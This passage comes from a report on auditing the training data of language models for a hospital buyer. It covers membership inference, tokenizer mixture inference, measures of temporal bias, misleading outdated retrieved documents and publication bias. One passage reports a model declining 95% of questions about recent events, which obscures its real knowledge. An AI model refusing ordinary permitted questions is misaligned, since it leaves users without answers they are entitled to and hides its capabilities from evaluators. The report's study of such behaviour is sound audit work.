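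They scored the training data on the same issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, marked which documents supported or opposed each policy, and the score was the number supporting minus the number opposing, divided by the sum of the two. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) / (839 + 217) = 0.59.

Across the eight issues, model and data scores had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation was already above 0.9 for Olmo 3's base model, so post-training did not create the pattern. It was 0.66 for Pythia, which is not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

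Ceron and colleagues call the relationship between the data and the models' answers "associative rather than causal". Each correlation rests on only eight points, and for Falcon2 the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A more serious problem is that the corpora resemble each other. RefinedWeb and Dolma 3 correlate at 0.956 on the same eight issues. Since Falcon2 correlates at 0.88 with RefinedWeb, it must mathematically also correlate at 0.70 or more with Dolma 3, which its developers did not use. A match between a model and its own corpus is therefore weak evidence that this particular corpus shaped the model.

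The similarity arises because RefinedWeb and most of Dolma 3 both come from Common Crawl. Web text in general may well give models these leanings, but only retraining on text with a different political mix would test that directly.

### Membership inference

Most buyers face a closed corpus, where the basic tool is membership inference, which means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it learns from, so those texts tend to have lower perplexity afterwards. To check whether a model's supplier used a particular clinical guideline, an auditor would:

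1. run the guideline through the model and record the probability of each token;
2. turn the probabilities into a score, such as perplexity or Min-K%, which averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens (the lowest 20%, say);
3. calculate the same score for comparable texts that were certainly not in the training data;
4. set a threshold that only 1% of those absent texts pass, and see whether the guideline passes it.

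The third step is the weak one. Low perplexity may reflect only stock phrases, so the auditor needs texts that were not in the training data but are just as predictable as the guideline. The obvious candidates are texts published after the model's release, but these are newer than the guideline. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that many early tests succeeded by distinguishing older text from newer text. When other researchers removed the difference in date, most methods did no better than guessing.

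Rossi and colleagues' own solution uses random strings that occur naturally in web text, such as shortened links and the hashes that identify software versions. Because these strings follow known rules, an auditor can generate any number of equally plausible fakes. The researchers made 127 fakes for each real string and tested whether the model's probabilities distinguished the real strings from the fakes. With 100 real strings per dataset, the method detected every training dataset they tried for Pythia and the first Olmo model and raised no false alarms on data held out of training.

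The fake strings must have exactly the same format as the originals, including capitalization. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated strings that did not match, the test produced false positives. The method suits code and technical forums better than medical texts, because clinical guidelines seldom contain hashes.

### Testing documents, collections and subsets

Niu, Ge and Huang (November 2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine weak signals from many passages and limit the errors. The auditor starts with single documents, splitting each into chunks, calculating several scores for each chunk, and merging the scores with a formula fitted to documents whose presence in or absence from the training data is already known. The auditor then compares each chunk with chunks from absent documents to get a p-value, which is roughly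 the share of absent chunks that look at least as suspicious.

The auditor then converts each p-value p to cot(πp) and averages the results over the document. A chunk with a p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, while one with 0.001 contributes 318. A few well-remembered passages can therefore reveal a long document, which a plain average would hide. Finally, the auditor compares the document's score with the scores of n other absent documents:

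document p-value = (1 + number of absent documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 absent documents, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. An auditor who flags only documents at that level would wrongly flag an absent document at most 1% of the time.

The collection test checks whether a whole set of documents, such as a medical publisher's archive, scores differently from a set of absent documents. It measures the gap between the two sets' scores, shuffles the documents between the sets many times, and counts how often chance produces a gap as large. The test can detect a difference even when no single document stands out.

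The subset test picks out individual documents from a collection while limiting false accusations. The auditor sorts the m documents by p-value and finds the largest rank r at which

p-value at rank r ≤ (r / m) × q

and flags every document up to that rank. Setting q at 10% means that, on average, at most 10% of the flagged documents are innocent. With 100 documents, for instance, the test could flag 20 of them if the twentieth-lowest p-value was 0.02 or less.

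| Training data | Model and stage | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 5% | Found by the subset test if half the collection was used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pythia 6.9B, pretraining | 15.6% | 23.0% | Under 10% |
| Synthetic web text | Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuning | 15.2% | 39.0% | Under a third |
| Medical questions and answers | Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 53.5% | 82.1% | About 75% |

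Perplexity alone identified only 4.2% of the scientific papers at a 1% false positive rate, so the framework is an improvement, but it still misses most pretraining documents. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, the collection test detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. Even when all the papers had been in the training data, the subset test identified only 11–13% of them. Niu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data is easier to detect because the model is trained on it several times.

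Rare cases cause the same problem here as in an open corpus. Suppose a hospital tests 1,000 articles, of which the supplier used 100. At a 1% false-positive rate, the document test would flag about 25 articles, 16 that the supplier used and 9 that it didn't.

The error limits hold only if the absent documents used for comparison are interchangeable with the absent documents in the collection under test. When Niu and colleagues filled the comparison set for the medical data with long answers, the share of false accusations rose above 10% in one setting. Similarly, a difference in subject or date can trigger the collection test even if the model was not trained on the collection.

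An auditor also needs the model's token probabilities and some documents known to be in the training data. The supplier could provide these. Without its help, Niu and colleagues suggest treating old Wikipedia articles as likely members and newly published text as non-members, but that brings back the problem of dates. The framework is most practical for a buyer whose vendor has fine-tuned an open model, because the buyer can compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

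### When the auditor sees only the model's text

Many model interfaces return text without probabilities. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) designed a test for models accessed this way. They wanted to detect contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in training data, but the method works on any dataset.

The auditor gives the model the start of a document and records the next token it predicts. The auditor then repeats the request with excerpts from three similar documents placed before the text, and notes whether the prediction changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The excerpts usually improve predictions on unfamiliar text but tend to disrupt them on text the model has memorised. Predictions change at only about 10% of positions, so the auditor tests 16 positions per document where a change is more likely. A test of 100 documents needs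 at most 3,200 requests.

On 11 open base models, the test distinguished datasets used in training from unused ones with an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dataset used in training scores higher than a randomly chosen unused one, so 0.5 is chance. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test identified 89% of the datasets used in training. However, the unused datasets all postdated the models' training data, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

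The method worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, which made their results unreliable. DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 showed no clear difference between texts they had probably trained on and texts from 2026. Lau and colleagues point out that capable models predict common text correctly with or without extra context, which leaves few changes to count. The method also requires an interface that lets the auditor write the beginning of the model's reply, and some suppliers have withdrawn that feature from newer models. Lau and colleagues conclude that such evidence alone cannot prove that a supplier used a dataset.

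### Reading a tokenizer's merge list

Membership inference concerns particular texts. An auditor can sometimes use the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, to estimate the shares of different languages or kinds of text in a hidden corpus. Some suppliers of closed models publish their tokenizers so that customers can predict costs.

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. The developer starts with single bytes (roughly, letters), finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text, merges it into a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) realised in *Data Mixture Inference* that this order reveals what was in the text, because each merge must have joined the most frequent pair at that point.

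Suppose a tokenizer's text was a mix of English and German, with English making up a share a. In samples of each language, the auditor counts how often three pairs occur per thousand (these figures are invented):

| Pair | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| th | 30 | 2 |
| ch | 6 | 26 |
| on | 18 | 8 |

If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ch", 30a + 2(1 − a) must be at least 6a + 26(1 − a), so English's share of the text, a, was at least 50%. If it then merged "ch" before "on", 6a + 26(1 − a) must be at least 18a + 8(1 − a), so English's share was at most 60%. Each further merge adds more limits. Because the auditor's samples never match the original text exactly, some limits will conflict, so Hayase and colleagues use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the shares that violate them least.

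The researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. For languages, the typical error was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points. For kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, it was about 1.3 points, since these share most of their vocabulary. The method also depends on good samples. When they estimated the languages in web text from samples of Wikipedia, the typical error rose to about 1.7 points.

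The method was applied to commercial tokenizers, all from 2024 or earlier. Its estimates for non-English text were 39% for GPT-4o and 3% for GPT-3.5. For German, the GPT-4o estimate was 1.8%. A hospital in Hamburg would find that figure useful, but an error of 1.7 points would be nearly as large as the figure itself.

A tokenizer's training text can also differ from the model's corpus. Hayase and colleagues estimated that the first Llama model's tokenizer was trained on text that was 23% books, although Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. They suspect that Meta used different text for the two. Some developers also reuse another company's tokenizer. Llama 3's tokenizer took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so those merges can't be used to infer what Meta's data contains.

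Later researchers have used tokenizers to look for particular datasets. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods, two of which involve training 96 comparison tokenizers on known data. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, argue that the evidence lies mainly in rare tokens. Every English tokenizer has a token for "the", but a token for the full name of an obscure drug suggests that the tokenizer's training text included a source that used the name often. Their method needs only 8 to 20 comparison tokenizers and is more accurate overall, though it sometimes does worse than the older approach when false positives are strictly limited.

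### Inspecting data by its origin

A buyer may care more about whose texts the vendor used than about individual texts. A hospital group might pay for a model trained on letters from all its clinics and suspect that the vendor used letters from only one. Xu, Xu and Chen (2023), in *Private Training Set Inspection in MLaaS*, proposed a test for such cases. They use the term "data origin" for what a group of texts comes from or describes, such as a clinic.

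The inspector trains a "shadow" model with the same design as the vendor's, using data from known sources. The inspector then feeds it groups of texts from sources that were in that data and sources that were not, and trains a small classifier to tell the two apart from the model's internal outputs. The classifier is then applied to the vendor's model to estimate which sources the vendor used. The inspector can estimate the bias of the hidden dataset from the biases of those sources.

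Xu and colleagues tried this on a small BERT model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, treating each film as a data origin. They correctly inferred whether reviews of a given film had been in the training data 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were best using the model's early layers and worst using its final output, which is all that most buyers see.

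The estimate of bias is less convincing. The researchers claim up to 99.3% confidence in it, but that number is the p-value of a test for a difference between the estimated and true distributions. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. Estimates based on random guesses also passed the test with 102 films, with a p-value of 0.66. With 374 films, both the random guesses and the estimate from the model's final output failed.

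The method also assumes that the inspector can sample origins at random from the population behind the vendor's data. Xu (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, says this requirement may be hard to meet in practice. Training a shadow copy of a modern foundation model would also cost far too much for almost any buyer. A buyer who has comparable texts that were not in the training data can use Niu and colleagues' collection test to address a similar question without a shadow copy.

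### Presence, share and effect

Suppose an audit proves that a model's training data included 100 discredited articles on heart disease. At 10,000 tokens each, they would make up about one in every six million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The same corpus might contain thousands of articles that correct them, or none, and membership inference cannot measure that balance unless the auditor already has a representative sample of the relevant texts. A negative result is not reassuring either, because the tests miss many pretraining documents.

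An auditor can use a tokenizer to estimate shares of the text, but only for broad categories. The auditor might estimate that 2% of the text was German but learn nothing about how the German pages describe women's symptoms.

Even an exact count from an open corpus leaves the effect on the model's behaviour unknown. The supplier may have repeated some documents, and post-training may have suppressed or strengthened what the model learned from them. Evidence of a biased source is a reason for the hospital to test the model's answers on that subject, but it should run those tests even if it finds no such evidence.

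## How temporal bias arises and how to measure it

An auditor who cannot see a corpus can still estimate the age of its text, because facts and wording change over the years and a model's behaviour gives clues to which version it learned. But temporal bias covers three faults, and a test for one can miss the others.

The most familiar fault is an outdated answer about the present. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds without indicating that they might be out of date. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge appears to end.

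Anachronism is the opposite fault, in which a model applies present-day assumptions to the past. Suppose our hospital uses a model to review its archive, and the model marks a doctor as negligent for not treating a stomach ulcer with antibiotics in 1975, when nobody knew that bacteria cause most ulcers.

Lookahead bias arises when a model's knowledge of later events spoils a test of forecasting. If the hospital wanted to know whether a model could have spotted Covid-19 in referral letters from January 2020, a model trained on text from 2023 would probably pass, but that would be little evidence of how it would handle the next unknown disease. Newer training data makes outdated answers less common but leaves fewer recent events for a fair test of forecasting.

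### Old text in new crawls

A new crawl picks up many old pages, including outdated copies of pages that have since changed. For example, other sites copy Wikipedia articles and keep the copies online long after editors have revised the originals. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone et al., 2024) found that a 2023 Common Crawl dump contained many versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016.

Removing duplicates should reduce this problem, but developers' tools miss many copies. C4 kept two pages that differed only in spacing. RefinedWeb's developers excluded wikipedia.org, yet the corpus contained Wikipedia articles from other sites. Olmo 3's rule of keeping the most recently crawled copy helps only if the software recognises the pages as copies.

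Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. The Pile, Pythia's training corpus, includes three copies of a March 2020 Wikipedia dump by design, and the standard Pythia models' knowledge closely matches that month. Deduplication removed the extra copies and gave older copies from the web more influence, so the knowledge of a Pythia version trained on the deduplicated text best matches an earlier date.

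Corpora also cover the years unevenly. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three corpora derived from Common Crawl and found that vocabulary, topics and document length all drifted over time. Some of this drift came from the crawler. When Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, the number of distinct websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two.

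To see whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on each year's text. Each model best predicted text from years close to its own, and its performance fell faster on later years than on earlier ones. The faster decline is the one that affects buyers, because they use models on text written after the training data.

Since late 2022, language models have also written a growing amount of the text on the web. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, using pages from before 2022, when such text was rare, to help correct for false alarms. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous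 two years. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, and lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

AI-generated text weakens the link between a page's date and the age of its contents. In 2026, a supplement shop might publish an article about heart attacks written by a model whose training data ends in 2023. Visokay and colleagues measured the amount of AI text but not how current its facts are, so the size of this effect is unknown.

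### Finding the effective cutoff from perplexity

The effective cutoff is the date whose version of a source the model's knowledge matches best. It can differ from the cutoff that the supplier reports, and it can also differ between sources. Cheng and colleagues estimate it by measuring the model's perplexity on successive versions of the same pages. For Wikipedia, they:

1. took 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023;
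2. ran the first 512 tokens of each version through the model and recorded its perplexity;
3. discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values for each month, because a page that briefly became a redirect, for example, would distort the result;
4. averaged the remaining values for each month;
5. rescaled these averages to run from 0 to 1;
6. took the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff.

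The rescaling in step 5 uses the formula

relative perplexity = (month's average − lowest average) / (highest average − lowest average)

Suppose the averages range from 8 in June 2019 to 10 in April 2016, with March 2023 at 8.5. June 2019 then scores 0, April 2016 scores 1 and March 2023 scores 0.25. Rescaling lets the researchers compare the shapes of the curves for models whose raw perplexities are not comparable, and it doesn't change which month is lowest.

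RedPajama, an open model from 2023, had a much earlier effective cutoff than its training data suggested. The data included a Wikipedia dump from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the open corpus for text resembling the 5,000 articles and matched each result to the monthly version it differed from least. More than 80% of the matches were to versions from before 2023, and most of these came from the web crawls rather than the Wikipedia dump. A supplier could truthfully have reported March 2023 as the data's latest date, but a buyer would have learned little from it about the model's knowledge.

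The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, but the method still works for anyone with access to token probabilities. It also works with fewer than 5,000 pages. Results for three of the models stayed reliable with 100 documents per month but not with 50. If the hospital had the weights and an archive of 100 clinical guidelines in their successive versions, it could estimate the effective cutoff for the guidelines, which would be more useful to it than a figure for Wikipedia. The lowest point is often a broad dip, so the result is better reported as a range of months.

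### Testing a model with dated news questions

A buyer that sees only a model's answers can ask it about news events instead. Pęzik and colleagues wrote 1,713 questions, about seven for each week since 2021, whose answers nobody could have known before the news broke. One question is who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searches for dates after which the average score drops abruptly.

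| Model | Supplier's stated cutoff | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Suppliers have since released newer models, but the pattern is still a reason not to trust a single cutoff date. Asking a model for its cutoff is no more reliable. Grok-4's answer was November 2023, a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021.

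Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two drops may have been trained in two stages, with much less recent text in the second. That is possible, but five models from four suppliers show a drop in the same fortnight of February 2023. A change in the questions, or in web data that all four suppliers used, would explain this better than four separate training schedules. Refusals also make the results harder to interpret, because if a model has learned to decline questions about recent events, its answers may understate its knowledge of them. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024.

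### The verb-tense test

In August 2026, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues published a simpler test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave base models the words "In [year] there" and looked at the probabilities for the next word. A model should favour "was" or "were" after "In 1960 there", and "will", "is" or "are" after "In 2040 there". The model's implicit current year is the first year for which the present and future forms together are more probable than the past forms.

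Across 13 base models, the year estimated by the verb test differed from the end of the pretraining data by 0.85 years on average. The perplexity method, applied to Wikipedia, was off by 2.71 years. A version of the verb test that also names a month had an average error of 0.75 years, although its estimate for one model was five years too late.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older perplexity method, which Cheng and colleagues designed to find the version of a source that a model knows best, not the date its data ends. For RedPajama the method gave June 2019, which van Adrichem and colleagues count as a four-year error. Judging by the contents of the corpus, however, that date was correct for what the method was designed to find. The verb test is better for checking a supplier's stated cutoff, but the perplexity method is better for finding out which edition of a guideline the model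 has absorbed.

The implicit year follows the training data closely. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each verb form followed "In [year] there" in samples of the corpus for OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. The switch to present and future forms came in 2020 in the data for the first stage of pretraining and in 2024 in the data for the second. The 7-billion-parameter model's implicit year moved from 2022 to 2024 between the same stages.

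A model's answer to "What year is it?" has a different origin. Before post-training, a small OLMo 2 model gave widely scattered answers to ten prompts about the current year. After the first step of post-training, which used example conversations, it answered 2023 to all ten.

### Attempts to change a model's current year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried three ways to move both years to new targets between 1900 and 2250 in versions of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They added a standing instruction (a "system prompt") that named the current year, fine-tuned on conversations in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount, and edited a few of the model's weights directly.

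| Method | Stated year correct | Implicit year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, after training with such instructions | 94.6% of 351 targets | 1.7% of 351 targets |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implicit year | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8, the others within six years |

Fine-tuning moved the implicit year toward the target when the target was in the near future. A model aimed at 2041 reached 2040, and one aimed at 2058 reached 2050. For targets far from the original year, such as 1988 or 2223, the implicit year stayed close to 2020.

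Larger models were easier to correct, but not reliably so. Given only an instruction, Qwen 3.5 27B stated the right year every time and used the matching verb tense for 53.3% of targets, the best result among the models tested. The 9-billion-parameter model from the same family also stated the right year every time but used the matching tense for only 1.1% of targets.

Older work suggests that factual knowledge is easier to shift than verb tense. For *Set the Clock* (2024), Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions, each of which had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2, whose pretraining data ran to September 2022, gave answers that best fitted 2019. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it already sometimes answered correctly. On other questions, its score against the 2022 answers rose by up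 to 62%, even though the prompts did not mention a date.

Fine-tuning can lead a model to prefer the newest answer it knows, though it has wider limits as a remedy for bias. If the hospital only adds today's date to every prompt, the model will probably repeat the date correctly but may not apply the current guideline.

### Present-day assumptions about the past

To measure anachronism, a researcher needs a reliable record of how things looked at the time. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) used historical weather reports, mostly in German, for which climate historians had already rated each month's temperature from −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) relative to the local norm. Six models rated 702 quotations from 1500 to 2000 on the same scale, and Creanga and Dinu subtracted the historians' rating from each model's.

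All six models erred more towards warmth as the quotations became more recent, by 0.13 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 0.34 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) points per century. Gemini rated quotations from the 1500s 0.33 points too cold on average and those from 1900–1949 about 1 point too warm. A historian who used these ratings to compare centuries would find a rise in warmth that was partly due to the model's errors.

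The models might have been reading the dates in the quotations and adjusting for them. To check, Creanga and Dinu removed four-digit years and phrases such as "Anno Domini" and repeated the test on four of the models. Between 96% and 122% of the trend remained. Creanga and Dinu conclude that the models apply present-day expectations instead of reading the period correctly.

The trend is real, but this explanation for it is less certain. Even with dates removed, old spellings such as "schney" (modern German "Schnee", snow) can reveal that a report is centuries old. A model that inferred the period and associated earlier centuries with colder weather would produce the same pattern, including the cold errors before 1800. That would still be a mistake, because the scale is relative to each period's own normal, but the model would be misusing the date it had inferred. The trend also accounts for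 only 1–5% of the variation in the errors, so most of the models' errors had other causes.

Anachronism can also affect how a model writes. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) draws 866 questions from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930, avoiding famous works that models might have memorised. Some questions ask a model to write as a particular kind of person, such as an American fashion writer of the 1870s, and another model judges the result against what such people wrote. None of the models tested was fully persuasive.

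*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, found that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples imitated period style fairly well but was unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism. The newer results from Underwood and colleagues fit that view. When models had to choose the authentic words for a gap in a period text, fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to the 39.5% scored by Talkie, a larger model trained only on text from before 1931. On questions that called for a whole passage from a given point of view, fine-tuning raised Qwen's score only from 9.5% to 14.9%, while Talkie scored 24.9%.

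### Knowledge of later events

Financial researchers have studied lookahead bias most closely, because they routinely test forecasting methods on past data. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares more than tripled during the next day's trading. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If a researcher had shown it the headline and asked for a forecast, a correct answer would not have been evidence of forecasting skill, because the model could have recalled the outcome.

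Gao and colleagues turn this query into a measure of recall by adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". A score near 1 means that the model commits itself to an answer, and a score near 0 means that it chooses "unknown". Average recall was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero in the year after they ended. The researchers then check whether the model's forecasts from headlines are more accurate where its recall is high. In outline, they fit

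next-day return = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

If d is positive, the forecasts work better on days the model seems to remember, which suggests that memory is helping them. On average, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher for each step up in the forecast, such as from "neutral" to "good". When recall was one standard deviation higher (a typical amount of variation), that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

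The extra effect vanished for 2024, after the model's training data ended. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because recall was near zero for almost every company that year, so there was little variation to test. The model's answers to the query without a headline also predicted returns in the earlier years, which is more convincing evidence.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that telling a model to answer as if its knowledge stopped at an earlier date helps only in part. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved on these instructions by having the model first recall relevant knowledge. The gains were largest on counterfactual questions, where the later event is related to the question only as a cause or consequence. Researchers also hide names and dates, but a model can often recognise an event from the remaining details. For example, if a hospital deleted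 the dates from its letters of early 2020, some would still describe an unusual pneumonia in people returning from Wuhan.

### Retrieving current documents

The usual remedy for outdated answers is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt for the model to answer from. This avoids retraining and works well when the documents are current. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in which official medical advice, law, software documentation or platform rules had changed. One concerns beta-blockers, which doctors used to prescribe routinely after heart attacks even when the heart still pumped normally. When the researchers supplied an up-to-date document, four open models followed it in 97–100% of trials.

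Models also follow outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that each model answered correctly on its own and added a genuine but superseded document. Llama then got 30% of them wrong and Qwen 37%. Explicitly instructing the models to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Stronger models are also susceptible, and one outdated document per question overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

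Search software does little to prevent this. *HoH* (2025) found that retrieval systems returned outdated passages more than half the time, and that these passages harmed answers much more than irrelevant ones did. An old guideline uses almost the same words as its replacement, so ranking by relevance does little to favor the new one.

Dates on the documents are of limited help. For 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and changed only the stated date of the question. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt also stated when the advice had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A search method that favoured recent documents reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10 percentage points, and it needed accurate dates.

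This makes record-keeping as important as the choice of model. The hospital should remove withdrawn guidelines from the collection the system searches. If staff need the old versions, each should show the date it stopped applying.

### Models trained only on text up to a date

Retrieval cannot remove lookahead bias, because adding documents does not erase what a model has already learned. The most direct solution is to train a model only on text written up to the date in question. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by crawl date, which excludes later text but does not ensure that a model's knowledge is current up to its cutoff.

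The series makes it possible to measure how much hindsight improves a model's apparent ability to predict returns. Yan and colleagues had the models classify 61,290 company headlines as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When they rated each headline with a model whose data ended the year before, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 33.0. Most of the apparent skill therefore did not depend on hindsight. The differences between the 2024 model's ratings and the earlier ones carried additional information about returns, at 26.4 basis points per standard deviation. Some of that may reflect a slightly better model rather than hindsight, since average benchmark scores rose from 39.4 for the 2013 model to 41.8 for the 2024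 one.

Each of these models took about 2,000 processor-hours to train, compared with well over a million for the largest Olmo 3 model, but they are much less capable as a result. The 2024 model scored 23.7% on a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. It can rate a headline, but it is not reliable enough for a hospital to use on referral letters.

Less text is also available for earlier cutoffs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text dated between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from digitised library books. They removed modern additions such as library stamps and web addresses. To keep modern ideas out of post-training, they limited its answers to words from a historical source passage and common function words such as "the".

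The model still learned about some later events, such as the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both cases to library catalogues, which may date every volume of a journal or series by its first issue. A volume from the 1960s could then appear to predate 1913.

Measured leakage was low, but so was the model's overall knowledge. In a test on historical events, one version showed some knowledge of 20.3% of events up to 1913 and 0.6% of later ones. For Talkie, whose cutoff is 1930, the figures were 53.3% before the cutoff and 0.9% after it. Talkie could also name the US president in 1936. A more capable model can make better use of whatever leaks in, so filtering has to become stricter as these models improve. These tests also cannot detect subtler leaks, such as attitudes that became common only after the cutoff.

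The hospital can avoid lookahead bias more easily by testing its model only on letters written after the end of the training data. The measured cutoff is a better guide to that date than the stated one, but both tests of it are approximate, so a margin of several months is sensible. Recent letters are also better for predicting how the model will perform in use. Across 19 open models and 12 collections of dated test questions, Thomas and colleagues found that the latest year's score predicted the next year's with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years.

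## How confirmation bias enters a corpus and shows in a model

Researchers use "confirmation bias" for at least three problems with language models, and each needs its own test. Selective publication affects the corpus, because people write up and publish results that support their expectations more often than results that don't. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Confirmatory testing is a model's habit of looking only for evidence that would fit its current guess.

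All of these could affect our hospital. If journals published mostly the favourable trials of a heart drug, a model might overrate the drug. If a nurse typed "I think this is anxiety, do you agree?", a sycophantic model would agree. If the model itself had suggested anxiety, it might then recommend asking the patient about stress but not about a swollen leg.

The labels are easy to mix up. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, use "input confirmation bias" to mean the effect of a leading question, such as one asking which health risks scientists have proved for the flavour enhancer MSG. This is close to sycophancy, and a model that resists such questions could still test its own guesses badly.

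### Publication bias as training data

One-sided selection is easiest to measure in science, because many papers state a hypothesis and report whether the results supported it. Fanelli (2010), in *"Positive" Results Increase Down the Hierarchy of the Sciences*, sampled 2,434 such papers from 20 disciplines and found that 84% reported full or partial support. The share ranged from 70.2% in space science to 91.5% in psychology and psychiatry, and the odds of a positive result were 3.6 times higher in clinical medicine than in space science. Fanelli used the share of positive results as a rough measure of researchers' confirmation bias, but the share could also be high because researchers choose hypotheses that are likely to be true.

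Registered Reports help separate these explanations. A journal that uses this format reviews the plan for a study and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 randomly chosen standard papers in psychology. Results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the standard papers but only 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of the difference may arise because researchers choose the format for risky ideas or for repeating doubtful studies. But a gap of 52 percentage points is hard to explain without some selection or false positives in the standard papers.

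Much of the selection happens before researchers submit anything to a journal, and no crawler or filter can recover results that were never written up. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a finding by Franco and colleagues that this happened to about two-thirds of the null results from a group of US-funded experiments.

These rates describe journals rather than a model's corpus. Academic papers are a small part of a corpus like Olmo 3's. Most of it is web pages, which include press releases that may be even more positive than the papers, but also arguments about studies that failed to replicate.

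### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes a single number for the distortion:

null result gap = share of hypotheses the literature presents as successful − share that are true or that replicate

For psychology, Chauhan calculates this as 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. If both numbers were right, the literature would present 56 more of every 100 hypotheses as successful than the evidence supports.

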